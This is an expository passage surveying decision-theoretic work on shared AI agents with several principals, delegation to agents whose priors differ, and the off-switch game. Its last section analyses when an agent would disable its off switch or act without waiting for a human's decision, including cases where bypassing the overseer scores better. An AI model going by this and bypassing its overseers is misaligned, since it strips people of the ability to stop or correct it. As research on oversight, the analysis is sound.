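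Mongin had considered a principle of his own that counted agreement only when people rank both the probabilities and the utilities the same way. He showed that it escapes the impossibility theorem, but concluded from the urn example that it wasn't good enough. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. They add that a planner who knew the individuals' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle could also infer the private information behind those beliefs. In the urn example, Alice gives probability zero to having drawn a black ball, which reveals her draw.

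The problem in the urn example comes from Alice and Bob having different information, so it disappears once they have shared enough of it. It would not arise if they differed only in their priors.

### A group that updates like a Bayesian

Dietrich finds a further weakness in the restricted principle. Suppose everyone wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, while others think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. They agree about the probability that matters to the choice, but their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs about what the advisers said and whether it was true.

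His *minimal* Pareto principle therefore counts agreement only when people have the same probabilities for everything. He adds two axioms. The group must update its preferences by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, and small changes in individual preferences must have small effects on the group's. If there are at least three possible states, these axioms imply a weighted sum of utilities and a geometric pool of beliefs.

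The principle may seem to have nothing to say about Alice and Bob, who disagree about the colour. But Dietrich proves that the utility weights may depend on people's utilities and not on their beliefs. The agent must therefore give Alice and Bob the weights it would give them if they agreed about everything. With equal weights it halves the cake, and it does the same with every later cake, because no observation can change whose interests it serves. (A cake that can only be red or green needs a third possible colour before the theorem applies.)

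In the duel, averaging the men's updated beliefs led to a choice that conflicted with the group's earlier plans. If the agent instead pools their beliefs geometrically, the value of the duel rises from −0.74 to 0.01 when the men learn about the weapon. The agent then slightly favours fighting, but this change is consistent with its plans. Dietrich conjectures that no agent can satisfy both his updating axiom and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's stronger Pareto principle unless it takes all its beliefs from one person.

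*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) finds that linear pooling also updates consistently when the group learns only about its *common ground*, the propositions to which all members already gave the same probability. In the paper's example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to the claim that their country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the first claim is true, the pooled probability of the second rises to 0.667, whether they pool before or after updating.

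This is because when every principal gave the new fact the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the influence weights in the linear pool don't change. Gordienko and colleagues describe such learning as fair because nobody starts with an advantage. Critch and Russell's agent would also leave the principals' influence unchanged in these cases, as there would be no bet to settle. But an agent usually cannot limit its learning to what its principals already agree about. Alice and Bob give different probabilities to the cake's colour and to the result of any trip by the risky route.

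### Agreement that survives the evidence

Another test is whether people will still agree after they have learned more. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, studies people who watch a random process and update their beliefs about the laws behind it. His "eventual Pareto" principle counts only the preferences that stay stable in the long run. It implies that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of utilities but barely restricts the planner's beliefs.

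The bet on the cake fails this test, because Bob no longer prefers the bet once the cake turns out to be red. A longer series of cakes would not help if Alice and Bob both learned how often the bakery makes red ones. Their forecasts would converge, and two people with the same forecast never both prefer betting on the next cake to sharing it. An agent with equal utility weights would again split the cake in half.

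Pivato and Tchouante look for uncertain events whose probabilities people nearly agree on from the start. Suppose Alice and Bob have different ideas about how much the cake weighs, but both think nearly identical weights are about equally likely. Then both will give a probability of about one half to the sixth decimal digit of the weight being even. The later the digit, the closer their probabilities become. Poincaré used this idea to explain why people agree about the odds in roulette without understanding the mechanics of each spin.

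Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences in the limit of such a sequence. The principle holds if and only if the group maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and it doesn't constrain the group's beliefs. In the example, Alice and Bob both prefer half the cake to a gamble on a distant decimal. The agent has to respect this preference, but not their preference for the bet on colour.

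A separate principle for beliefs covers options with only two possible outcomes, where everybody ranks those outcomes in the same order. If the group's members maximise expected utility, it implies that the group's belief is a weighted average of the members' beliefs. In the route example, Alice and Bob both prefer a successful delivery to a failed one, so the agent's forecast for the first trip must lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

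Pivato and Tchouante think that how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and how to weigh their beliefs is a question about evidence, so one theorem should not be used to settle both. Keeping the questions separate would let the designers of a shared agent improve its forecasts without reconsidering whose interests it serves. Critch and Russell's policy does not allow this, because a principal who predicts better also gains influence over what the agent tries to achieve.

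### Bets and other gains

The principles discussed so far reject almost every agreement that depends on a disputed probability, including some that would be good for everyone. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep more of these agreements. They endorse a change if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and there is at least one shared belief under which each of them would expect to be better off. Dietrich describes this as restricting the Pareto principle to agreements that a shared belief could rationalise.

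In the cake example, the bet passes the criterion only if some shared probability p for red makes 30p greater than 20 for Alice and 30(1 − p) greater than 20 for Bob. This would require p to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3, so the bet fails. If cutting the cake ruined most of it, so that half was worth only 12, the bet would pass, because at p = 0.5 it is worth 15 to each. Alice and Bob would then both gain from keeping the cake whole, even if they shared that belief about its colour.

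The criterion can reject a bet without showing that an equal split is better, so the agent still needs another rule to choose between them. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and rule out some bets outright. They call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of people's beliefs. For Alice and Bob, those averages give red any probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

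The original bet is inefficient at every probability in the range. At 0.9, for example, it is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If the agent instead tossed a weighted coin, giving Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and halving it otherwise, she would still expect 27, but Bob would expect 6. A similar coin toss improves on the bet at the other probabilities. Halving the cake is efficient at all of them, so an agent choosing between these two policies by this criterion would halve it.

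The 2018 version of *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, by Blume, Cogley and colleagues, applies a similar concern to markets, describing conditions under which restrictions on trade are desirable when people's beliefs differ. A shared agent could similarly cap each principal's influence weight. With a cap of 2/3, the agent would halve every cake, because it gives Alice the whole cake only when her weight is above 2/3. A looser cap would permit some betting. If the principals have logarithmic utility and their shares equal their weights, a cap of 0.8 leaves Bob at least a fifth of everything, however badly he predicts.

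### Telling beliefs from tastes

All of these repairs assume that the agent knows what its principals believe. Suppose Alice actually gives red a probability of 0.5 but enjoys red cake much more than green. A whole red cake is worth 54 to her and half of one is worth 36, while a whole green cake is worth 6 and half of one is worth 4. She values the bet at 0.5 · 54 = 27 and the equal split at 0.5 · 36 + 0.5 · 4 = 20, as before. She gives every possible policy the same value as the Alice who is 90% sure of red and does not care about the colour, so an observer could not tell the two apart from any choice made before seeing the cake.

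If Bob has a matching taste for green cake, giving each of them their favourite colour produces a total of 54, compared with 40 from sharing. Their agreement is then genuine, and an agent that mistook it for a bet and halved the cake would make both of them worse off.

In a 2022 draft of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante report that Duffie and Sprumont reject the weakened Pareto principles partly because of this problem. Sprumont keeps the full principle and works directly with people's preferences over policies, without separating beliefs from utilities. The drawback is that the group's choices no longer fit any single belief and utility function. Dietrich notes that the same problem can instead make people more cautious about Pareto principles, because any agreement might hide a spurious one.

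An agent can ask Alice whether she likes red cake. This seems good enough in simple cases, but the repair then depends on honest reports. If the agent ignores bets but respects tastes, two people who want to bet have a reason to describe their forecasts as tastes.

### Fairness and cooperation

Critch does not recommend the policy his theorem describes. In the interview with Filan, he called the theorem "not normative" and partly a negative result, because the policy can lead to bad outcomes. The policy gets people to cooperate by letting them bet on their own false beliefs, then penalises those who were mistaken. He saw this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness and had no settled view of how to balance them.

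He used the interview itself as an example. Suppose Critch assumes that the recording service respects his privacy, and Filan knows that it does not. Critch agrees to take part and later finds out that someone has downloaded the audio, including his neighbours' conversations. Both wanted the interview beforehand, but Critch would have refused if he had known what Filan knew. An agent that settles such bets at every step for as long as it runs could do far more damage to a principal with poor forecasts. Asked how his work might do harm, Critch imagined somebody simply running the formula, with people unwittingly signed up to a policy that looked excellent to each of them at the start, though he thought this unlikely.

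The argument for the policy is that without it the parties may never reach an agreement. Negotiators may not know the value of the other side's outside option, which is what that side gets if the talks fail, so any value they leave unclaimed increases the risk that someone walks away. Suppose Alice's and Bob's outside options are each equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 30, independently of each other. The probability that both accept is 0.25 for an equal split, worth 20 to each, and 0.72 for the bet, which each values at 27.

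Alice and Bob together overestimate what these extra agreements are worth. Suppose both outside options are worth 22. They would refuse to share the cake but would accept the bet. Under any single probability for red, however, the bet is worth a total of 30 to them, while their outside options are worth 44, so at least one of them would do better to walk away. The same is true whenever they need a bet on the colour to reach agreement, because under a single belief a coin toss could give them just as much.

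Critch's argument for cooperation must therefore rely on harms that the principals leave out of their valuations. He mentions wars over AI technology and companies that waste effort fighting over standards. Wars harm people who had no part in the negotiation, and the principals may also underestimate the harm to themselves. If they counted all this harm fully, their outside options might fall below 20, and they could agree to share the cake without a bet. The argument is strongest when failure to agree would be a disaster for others and there is no time to persuade the principals of the danger.

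Filan objected that we already accept institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market, and that they seem stable. Critch answered that plenty of people have revolted against the stock market, for example in Occupy Wall Street. He worried about a world in which the 1% best placed to predict end up controlling most resources. Filan replied that someone who knows little about individual companies can still buy an index fund. A principal of a shared agent can protect himself in a similar way, but only if he realises that he is a poor forecaster. If Bob adopts the average forecast of the other principals, weighted by their influence, his own influence never rises or falls.

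Critch proposes that principals share information first. He thinks an agent should treat beliefs and preferences differently, because we can improve people's beliefs by telling them things, but we generally try to leave their preferences alone. He would like researchers to design ways for the institutions that control powerful AI systems to share what they know, perhaps with a small reward for whoever knew it first.

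Suppose Alice and Bob both started with a flat prior over the share of red cakes that the bakery makes. Alice then saw eight cakes, all red, and Bob saw eight others, all green, which gives them their probabilities of 90% and 10% for red. If they share what they have seen, both move to 50%, the value of the bet falls from 27 to 15, and both prefer to halve the cake. At least one of them would have been wrong to sign any agreement that they lose in this way. If their priors had differed instead, sharing what they had seen would not remove the difference, and both would still want to bet.

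## Delegating to an agent whose prior differs from one's own

An agent with a single principal has no one to mediate between, but its prior may still differ from the principal's. Suppose the agent now works only for Bob. It shares his aim of maximising the reward but plans with Alice's prior, Beta(4,2), while Bob's is still Beta(2,4). There is one delivery to make. Bob can choose the route himself or hand the choice over completely. (The next section lets him intervene after the agent proposes an action.)

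To decide whether to delegate, Bob works out what the agent would do in every case, values that policy under his own prior, and compares the result with the value he expects from choosing the route himself. If the agent has seen nothing, it will take the risky route, which Bob values at 1/3. He values the safe route at 0.5, so he should choose for himself. Delegating can be worthwhile only if the agent knows something he doesn't.

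### How much private evidence is enough

Suppose the agent has privately seen two trial trips on the risky route. After s successes its forecast is (4+s)/8, which is exactly 0.5 if both trips failed. Let the agent take the safe route when the two tie. It then takes the risky route after one or two successes, when Bob's own forecasts would be 3/8 and 1/2. His prior gives probabilities of 20/42, 16/42 and 6/42 to zero, one and two successes, so he values delegation at

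20/42 · 1/2 + 16/42 · 3/8 + 6/42 · 1/2 = 19/42 ≈ 0.452

This is higher than 1/3 but still below 0.5. No result of two trials would make Bob himself prefer the risky route, so under his prior, an agent that sometimes takes it does worse in expectation than one that never does.

With ten private trials, Bob's probability for s successes is

(s+1)(11−s)(12−s)(13−s) / 18018

The agent's forecast is now (4+s)/16 and Bob's would be (2+s)/16. The agent takes the risky route after five or more successes. The last column below gives Bob's probability for each result times the gain he expects from the agent's choice over the safe route.

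| Successes | Bob's probability | Bob's forecast | Agent's route | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.706 | 0.375 or less | Safe | 0 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.4375 | Risky | −0.00699 |
| 6 | 0.082 | 0.5 | Risky | 0 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.5625 | Risky | 0.00333 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.625 | Risky | 0.00375 |
| 9 | 0.013 | 0.6875 | Risky | 0.00250 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.75 | Risky | 0.00092 |

The contributions add up to 0.0035, so delegating is worth about 0.5035 to Bob, slightly more than the safe route. He thinks the agent makes a mistake only after exactly five successes. If he could see the ten trials himself, he would avoid that mistake and expect about 0.5105. Bob would therefore prefer to see the trials, but he should delegate if he can't.

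Enough private information can therefore outweigh a different prior, though ten trials are barely enough. The agent's forecasts tie after four successes. If it took the risky route in that case, Bob would value delegation at 0.486 and should refuse. With unlimited trials, the agent would know the success rate and its prior would no longer matter. Bob would then value delegation at 0.5208, the same as knowing the rate himself.

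If the agent held Carol's firmer prior, Beta(40,20), no record of fewer than twenty trials could make it prefer the safe route, so Bob would still value delegation at 1/3. If the agent has Alice's prior but may have seen no trials, Bob needs to be about 98% sure that it saw ten before he delegates, because he stands to lose 1/6 by delegating to an uninformed agent and to gain only 0.0035 by delegating to an informed one.

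### Trusting the agent with any decision

Bob doesn't know what the agent believes, because he hasn't seen its evidence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a principal in this position. The principal assigns a probability to each of a finite set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies both the facts and the agent's beliefs about them. For Bob, a state would specify the road's success rate and the results of the agent's trials.

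A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state. The principal *values* the agent, in the paper's sense, if she expects at least as much from delegating as from any option she could pick herself, whatever the decision problem. When the two share the same aims, a theorem by Dorst and colleagues from 2021 shows that this is equivalent to *total trust*:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and threshold t

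E_π is the principal's expectation, and E(X) is the agent's expectation of X. If the principal learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must then expect X to be at least t too.

Bob does not totally trust an agent with Alice's prior. If he learned that the agent's forecast after ten trials was at least 0.75, he would infer that at least eight had succeeded, and his own forecast would be only 0.65. By the theorem, there must be some decision he should not delegate. One example is the same delivery with a safe route worth 0.7. The agent would take the risky route after eight or more successes, when Bob expects only 0.65 from it. He therefore values delegation at 0.698, which is less than 0.7, and should choose the safe route himself.

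More trials shrink the gap between the two forecasts but never eliminate it. There will always be some close decision that the principal would rather make himself, but the amount at stake becomes tiny. Total trust is therefore a strict standard for deciding whether to use an agent at all.

The standard is stricter still when the agent's aims may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues show that if the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the available acts include every way of doing one thing if some event happens and another if it doesn't.

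Much less agreement is enough if the principal delegates only some decisions. In one of the paper's examples, she gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the agent's probability will be either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is underconfident: if it gives 0.6, rain is certain, and if it gives 0.4, rain is impossible. The decision is whether to pay x for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. She loses nothing by delegating, whatever the price. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys exactly when it is going to rain, and at other prices it does what she would have done without it. But at a price of 0.9, the agent refuses the ticket even when it gives rain a probability of 0.6, whereas she would buy if she knew that forecast.

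### Accuracy, aims and reach

A principal often has to decide whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues study this case for gambles that one can accept or refuse. They calculate expected loss by adding up the sizes of the mistakes, both losing gambles accepted and winning gambles refused, weighted by the principal's probabilities for the states and the gambles. If the agent would face the same gambles as she would, she should delegate when its expected loss is no greater than hers. A mistake counts the same whether it comes from ignorance or from different aims, so an agent with better information can be worth using even if its aims differ slightly from hers.

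In the route example, suppose the agent has Bob's prior but earns a commission worth c to it for taking the risky route. After s successes in ten private trials, it takes that route if (2+s)/16 + c is above one half. With c = 1/8, it makes the same choices as the agent with Alice's prior, so delegation is again worth 0.5035. With any larger commission, the agent would also take the risky route after four successes, and Bob should refuse to delegate. If the agent has seen unlimited trials, Bob can tolerate a commission of up to about 0.155.

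So better information makes misaligned aims more tolerable, but only up to a point. A difference in priors matters less as the evidence grows, but the commission distorts the choice just as much. With unlimited trials and a commission of 1/8, delegation is worth 0.508 to Bob, compared with 0.5208 when the agent has Alice's prior and no commission.

The agent may also have access to different decisions, which the paper calls its *reach*. In one example, the principal can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and the agent can open these or two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims. If whoever decides gets a random box from those they can open, the principal expects 0.67 from deciding herself and 1.9 from delegating. She would still gain from delegating if the agent charged a fee smaller than the difference. Greater reach can also do harm if it brings worse options or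 riskier situations.

To compare principals and agents with different reach, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the gains from winning gambles accepted from the expected loss, and recommend whoever has the lower score. This rule has a flaw, because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss on top of the payoff that the agent failed to earn. Suppose Bob would face a sure gain of 1 and take it. The agent is equally likely to face a gain of 3, which it takes, or a gain of 2, which it wrongly refuses. It earns 1.5 on average, so Bob should delegate. But its score is −0.5 and his is −1, so the rule tells him to decide for himself. It would be safer to compare expected payoffs directly. (When both face the same gambles, the loss from mistakes and the expected payoff give the same ranking.)

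Either comparison requires the principal to assign probabilities to the agent's beliefs, aims and reach. If she delegates often, she can learn from the results by treating "delegate" and "decide myself" as the two arms of a bandit problem. Herrmann and colleagues caution that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high.

### A principal with no reliable prior

Bob's calculations so far depend on his prior, which he may not trust. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only that the state θ lies between 0 and 1, while the agent sees θ exactly. The principal wants an action equal to θ, but the agent wants θ + b, where b is a known bias between 0 and 1. She cannot pay the agent and can only restrict the actions it may choose. Her regret from an action a is (a − θ)², the loss compared with knowing the state and acting on it. She wants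 to minimize her largest expected regret over all states.

If she has to fix the set of permitted actions, one of two extremes is optimal. She can let the agent choose any action from 0 to 1, which limits her regret to at most b², or require the action 1/2, which limits it to at most 1/4. Full delegation is optimal when b is at most 1/2.

The principal can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. For b = 1/2, fixing the action at 1/2 and giving the agent full discretion both have a worst-case regret of 1/4. Suppose instead that she fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action limits the effect of the agent's upward bias when the state is low, and the discretion is useful when the state is high. The largest expected regret falls to 3/16.

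The optimal rule always permits one default action,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b))

The optimal mechanism excludes a range of actions just above the default action a₀ and usually permits an interval with random endpoints above this gap. Its largest expected regret is a₀². For a bias of b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41 and the regret about 0.17. The gap keeps the agent at the default in the lowest state, 0. There the agent wants an action of 0.5 and would leave the default for any permitted action closer to 0.5, so the principal must rule out everything between 0.41 and 0.59. He et al. prove that no other incentive-compatible mechanism, including a random one, does better. The same mechanism remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias.

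Their agent differs from the principal in its aims, not its prior, but we can apply the same criterion to Bob. If he always takes the safe route, his largest possible regret is 0.5, when the risky route always succeeds. If he delegates to an agent with Alice's prior and no evidence, his largest regret is also 0.5, when the risky route always fails. After ten private trials, the agent's largest expected regret is about 0.04, when the true success rate is near 0.37.

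A Bob with no prior would therefore delegate without hesitation, whereas the Bob with the Beta(2,4) prior gains only 0.0035 from delegating. His prior gives the risky route only a 3/16 probability of being the better one, and the agent's information is useful to him only in those cases. He should ask whether his pessimism is a considered judgement or just a number he gave because he had nothing better. If it is a considered judgement, minimising regret ignores the information in his prior.

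### An adviser who has to look for the evidence

In these examples, the agent already had its evidence. If it still has to gather the evidence, and doing so takes effort, Bob must also consider how hard it will work. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) analyses a decision maker and an adviser who share an aim but openly hold different priors.

The decision maker chooses a number a, and she and her adviser both want it to be as close as possible to an unknown state ω, with a loss of (a − ω)². Both have normal priors with the same variance, but hers has a mean of 0 and his has a mean of μ. The adviser can work to raise the probability of finding a noisy signal s of the state. He cannot falsify the signal, but he can hide it and claim to have found nothing.

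Suppose μ = 1 and the prior and the signal noise both have variance 1. After seeing a signal s, the decision maker wants an action of s/2 and the adviser wants s/2 + 1/2. The signal halves their disagreement, but the remaining disagreement makes the adviser better off hiding some low signals. If the decision maker expects him to find a signal half the time, he hides those between about −2.29 and −0.29. He reveals even lower signals because they convince him too that the action should be well below what she would choose if he said nothing.

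She allows for this, so when he reports nothing, she suspects he is hiding a low signal and chooses about −0.15 instead of 0. Che and Kartik call this the *prejudicial effect*. Under her prior, 37% of signals fall in the range he would hide, compared with only 17% under his.

If the adviser's effort were fixed, she would do best with one who shared her prior and hid nothing. But disagreement gives him more reason to work, and a signal is now valuable to him in three ways:

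- It reduces his uncertainty about the state, which is worth 0.5 to him and would be worth the same to a like-minded adviser.
- He expects it to move her action towards what he already thinks is right. This persuasion motive is worth μ² − (μ/2)² = 0.75.
- It lets him avoid the inference she draws from silence, which is worth about 0.32.

Che and Kartik prove that an adviser works harder the more their opinion differs from the decision maker's. They also prove that the decision maker is better off with some difference of opinion than with none. When the difference is small, the adviser hides very little, and the extra effort is worth more to the decision maker than the hidden signals.

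An adviser who differs only in aims does not provide the same benefit. Suppose he shares her prior but always wants a slightly higher action than she does. Once he has a signal, his reasons to hide it are the same as those of an adviser with a different prior. But he doesn't expect the evidence to bring her closer to his view, so he has no persuasion motive, and a small difference in aims need not help her. Combining the two kinds of difference can help. An adviser with μ = 1 who wants an action 0.5 lower than the one he thinks is accurate would agree with her after any signal and hide nothing. A signal is still worth 0.75 to him, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser.

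### Why handing over the decision can reduce effort

Che and Kartik then let the decision maker hand the decision to the adviser. In this version both can search for the signal, and both see it if either finds it. An adviser who controls the decision can interpret a signal as he thinks right, which makes finding one worth 0.25 more to him in the numerical example. But without a signal he can choose 1, his own best guess, instead of accepting the decision maker's choice of 0, and this makes a signal worth 1 less to him. Its value to him therefore falls from 1.25 to 0.5, and he works less, which Che and Kartik call complacency. They show that the decision maker should always keep the decision in this version, although she would work harder herself if she gave it up.

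Aghion and Tirole argued in 1997 that delegation encourages an agent to become informed. Che and Kartik attribute the difference between that result and their own to the earlier model's assumption that both sides agree on what to do when neither has learned anything. An agent with a different prior usually disagrees with the principal most at that point, as Bob's agent does about the first trip.

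The same complacency would arise with the three test drives on the risky route discussed earlier. They were worth about 0.1 per delivery to Alice when Bob chose the route, but would have been worth only 0.004 if she had chosen it. If the drives reduced the agent's reward by the equivalent of 0.02 per delivery, an agent with Alice's prior would make them to persuade Bob but not to inform its own choice.

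When each side's findings are private, it is harder to compare delegating with keeping the decision, because the adviser can hide signals from a decision maker who keeps control. Che and Kartik do not determine which is better for the decision maker with every possible adviser. If she can choose her adviser, she does best to keep the decision and pick someone whose prior differs slightly from hers. If she had to delegate, she would want someone who shares her prior.

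An agent can hide evidence without hurting the principal. Suppose the agent with ten private trials must show Bob either all of them or none, and Bob takes the safe route if he sees none. The agent will show him a record of seven or more successes and may hide one of five or six. But Bob would gain nothing by taking the risky route after five or six successes, so he expects 0.5105, the same as if he saw every record and more than he would get by delegating. In Che and Kartik's model, hidden signals hurt the decision maker because she adjusts her action to every piece of evidence, whereas Bob has only two routes to choose from.

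### Getting someone who disagrees to follow orders

If Bob keeps the decision, he may still need somebody else to carry it out. A driver with Alice's prior who is told to take the safe route will think the order is a mistake. In *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, Van den Steen (2010) asks how a manager gets authority over employees who openly disagree. He argues that this authority comes from the combination of firms owning the assets their employees work with and tying pay only loosely to results.

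The route example shows why. Suppose the driver receives a share k of the reward. Under the driver's prior, disobeying Bob and taking the risky route brings an expected gain of k(2/3 − 1/2), or k/6. This is 0.167 for a driver who keeps the whole reward, but only 0.017 for one who gets a tenth of it. The driver obeys if the expected loss from dismissal is larger than this gain. That loss is larger if Bob owns the van, because a dismissed driver then loses the van as well as the job. Paying for results usually helps to align an employee's aims with the employer's, but when the two already want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, such pay gives the employee a stronger reason to ignore instructions.

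Weak incentives and firm orders tend to reduce an agent's effort, because people tend to work harder on a plan they believe in. In *The Limits of Authority*, Van den Steen finds that when priors differ, allocating authority involves a trade-off between motivation and coordination. Suppose extra care raised the expected reward of either route by a tenth. A driver with Alice's prior who kept the whole reward would expect to gain 0.067 from taking care on the risky route and 0.05 on the safe one, so letting the driver choose the route would encourage more care. But several drivers who each followed their own priors might fail to coordinate, even if they had the same aim.

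Delegation has the opposite effect on effort in Che and Kartik's model because their adviser works to find evidence that will change someone else's decision, and loses that reason to work once the decision is his. The driver works to make a chosen plan succeed, and has more reason to do so if the driver would have chosen the same plan.

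## Oversight and shutdown when human and agent hold different priors

Bob can also keep control without choosing every route himself, by letting the agent propose an action and stopping it if he disagrees. This works only if the agent waits for his answer, and an agent that trusts its own forecast may have a reason to act without waiting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision by a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can bypass her and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to maximise her utility, but only she knows U.

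A rational human allows the action if U is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which cannot be less than the value of acting at once or of switching off. Compared with the better of those two, waiting gains

Δ = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] )

The robot expects to gain by waiting for the human's decision whenever it thinks the action's value, U, could be positive or negative. Suppose U is either 10 or −10, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human would block the action if U were −10. Even a robot that is 99% sure U is 10 gains 0.1 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off, since the human's choice reveals the sign of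 U.

The human's prior doesn't matter here because she knows U. In the original game, the robot is unsure what she wants, but the calculation is the same if the robot is instead unsure whether the action will work.

Her choice does have to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the robot's other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

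Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her responding to the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. A robot that is confident in its best guess has no reason to wait for an unreliable overseer's decision. The paper's example is that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

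### An overseer who is only partly informed

Now suppose the agent proposes a shortcut to Bob, worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. The agent gives success a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. They know each other's priors, but each keeps their own. If the agent waits, Bob reads a traffic report that is correct with probability q, which is at least one half, and then allows or stops the shortcut.

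A favourable report changes Bob's odds that the shortcut will succeed to (0.3/0.7) · q/(1−q), which is better than even only if q is above 0.7. In that case he follows the report. If q is lower, he stops the shortcut regardless of the report.

When Bob follows the report, the agent values waiting at

0.8 · q · 10 − 0.2 · (1−q) · 10 = 10q − 2

Acting at once is worth 6 to the agent, so it prefers to wait only if q is above 0.8. Under Bob's prior, waiting is worth 10q − 7 and acting at once is worth −4.

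| Accuracy q | What Bob does | Agent: wait | Agent: act | Bob: wait | Bob: act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always stops it | 0 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.75 | Follows the report | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 0.9 | Follows the report | 7 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | Follows the report | 8 | 6 | 3 | −4 |

When the report's accuracy q is 0.75, Bob and the agent both consider it informative and Bob would use it, but the agent would still rather bypass him. An unfavourable report would lower the agent's probability of success only to 0.57, so the agent would go ahead where Bob would stop. If an overseer follows the report, an agent that gives success a probability p above one half prefers to wait for the overseer only if q is greater than p, which is when the report could change the agent's own decision.

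The conflict disappears if Bob and the agent share a prior. If both gave success a probability of 0.8 and q was below 0.8, Bob would allow the shortcut even after an unfavourable report. Waiting would then be worth 6, the same as acting, and it would be worth more with a more accurate report. If both gave success a probability of 0.3, the agent would not want to act on its own forecast. With any shared prior, Bob uses the report exactly as the agent would, so waiting is never worse for either of them, provided that Bob knows everything the agent knows and waiting does not itself reduce the payoff.

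When q is below 0.8, the agent's only reason to bypass Bob is that their priors differ. Each reasons correctly from its own prior. At q = 0.75, bypassing Bob is a better policy than waiting only if such shortcuts work more than 75% of the time. An outsider who put the probability of success at 0.55, halfway between their priors, would side with Bob. At q = 0.6, the same outsider would side with the agent, because Bob would stop the shortcut even after a favourable report.

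Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, value waiting for any belief about U and any rate of human error. Let r₊ be the probability that the human chooses correctly when the action is good, and r₋ the probability when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

P(U ≥ 0) · r₊ · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · (1−r₋) · E[U | U < 0]

If Bob follows the report, r₊ and r₋ both equal q, which gives 10q − 2 again. If he always stops the shortcut, r₊ is 0 and r₋ is 1, so waiting is worth nothing. The formula accounts for Bob's errors only through their rates, so an agent that plans this way treats an overseer with a pessimistic prior the same as an irrational one who errs on the side of caution.

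### When the agent has information of its own

So far the agent has known nothing that Bob doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees something the other cannot. Both sides have the same prior and the game's structure is common knowledge, so any reluctance to wait in this model comes only from their different information.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that should delete files from a human's computer. The code is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows the type of code, and only the human knows the version. Running the code has these payoffs:

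| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human expects to lose by running the code on version 1.0 and to gain on version 2.0, so she allows it only on version 2.0 and the average payoff is 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and wait only with modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4. The gain arises because a human with version 1.0 would otherwise have stopped legacy code worth 3 to her. So a perfectly rational overseer with the same prior and aims as the assistant can still do better if it sometimes bypasses her.

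Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the agent's observations add nothing to the human's. Bob's case meets this condition because the agent has no private information about the shortcut, but the agent still prefers not to wait when q is below 0.8. The theorem therefore depends on the human and agent sharing a prior.

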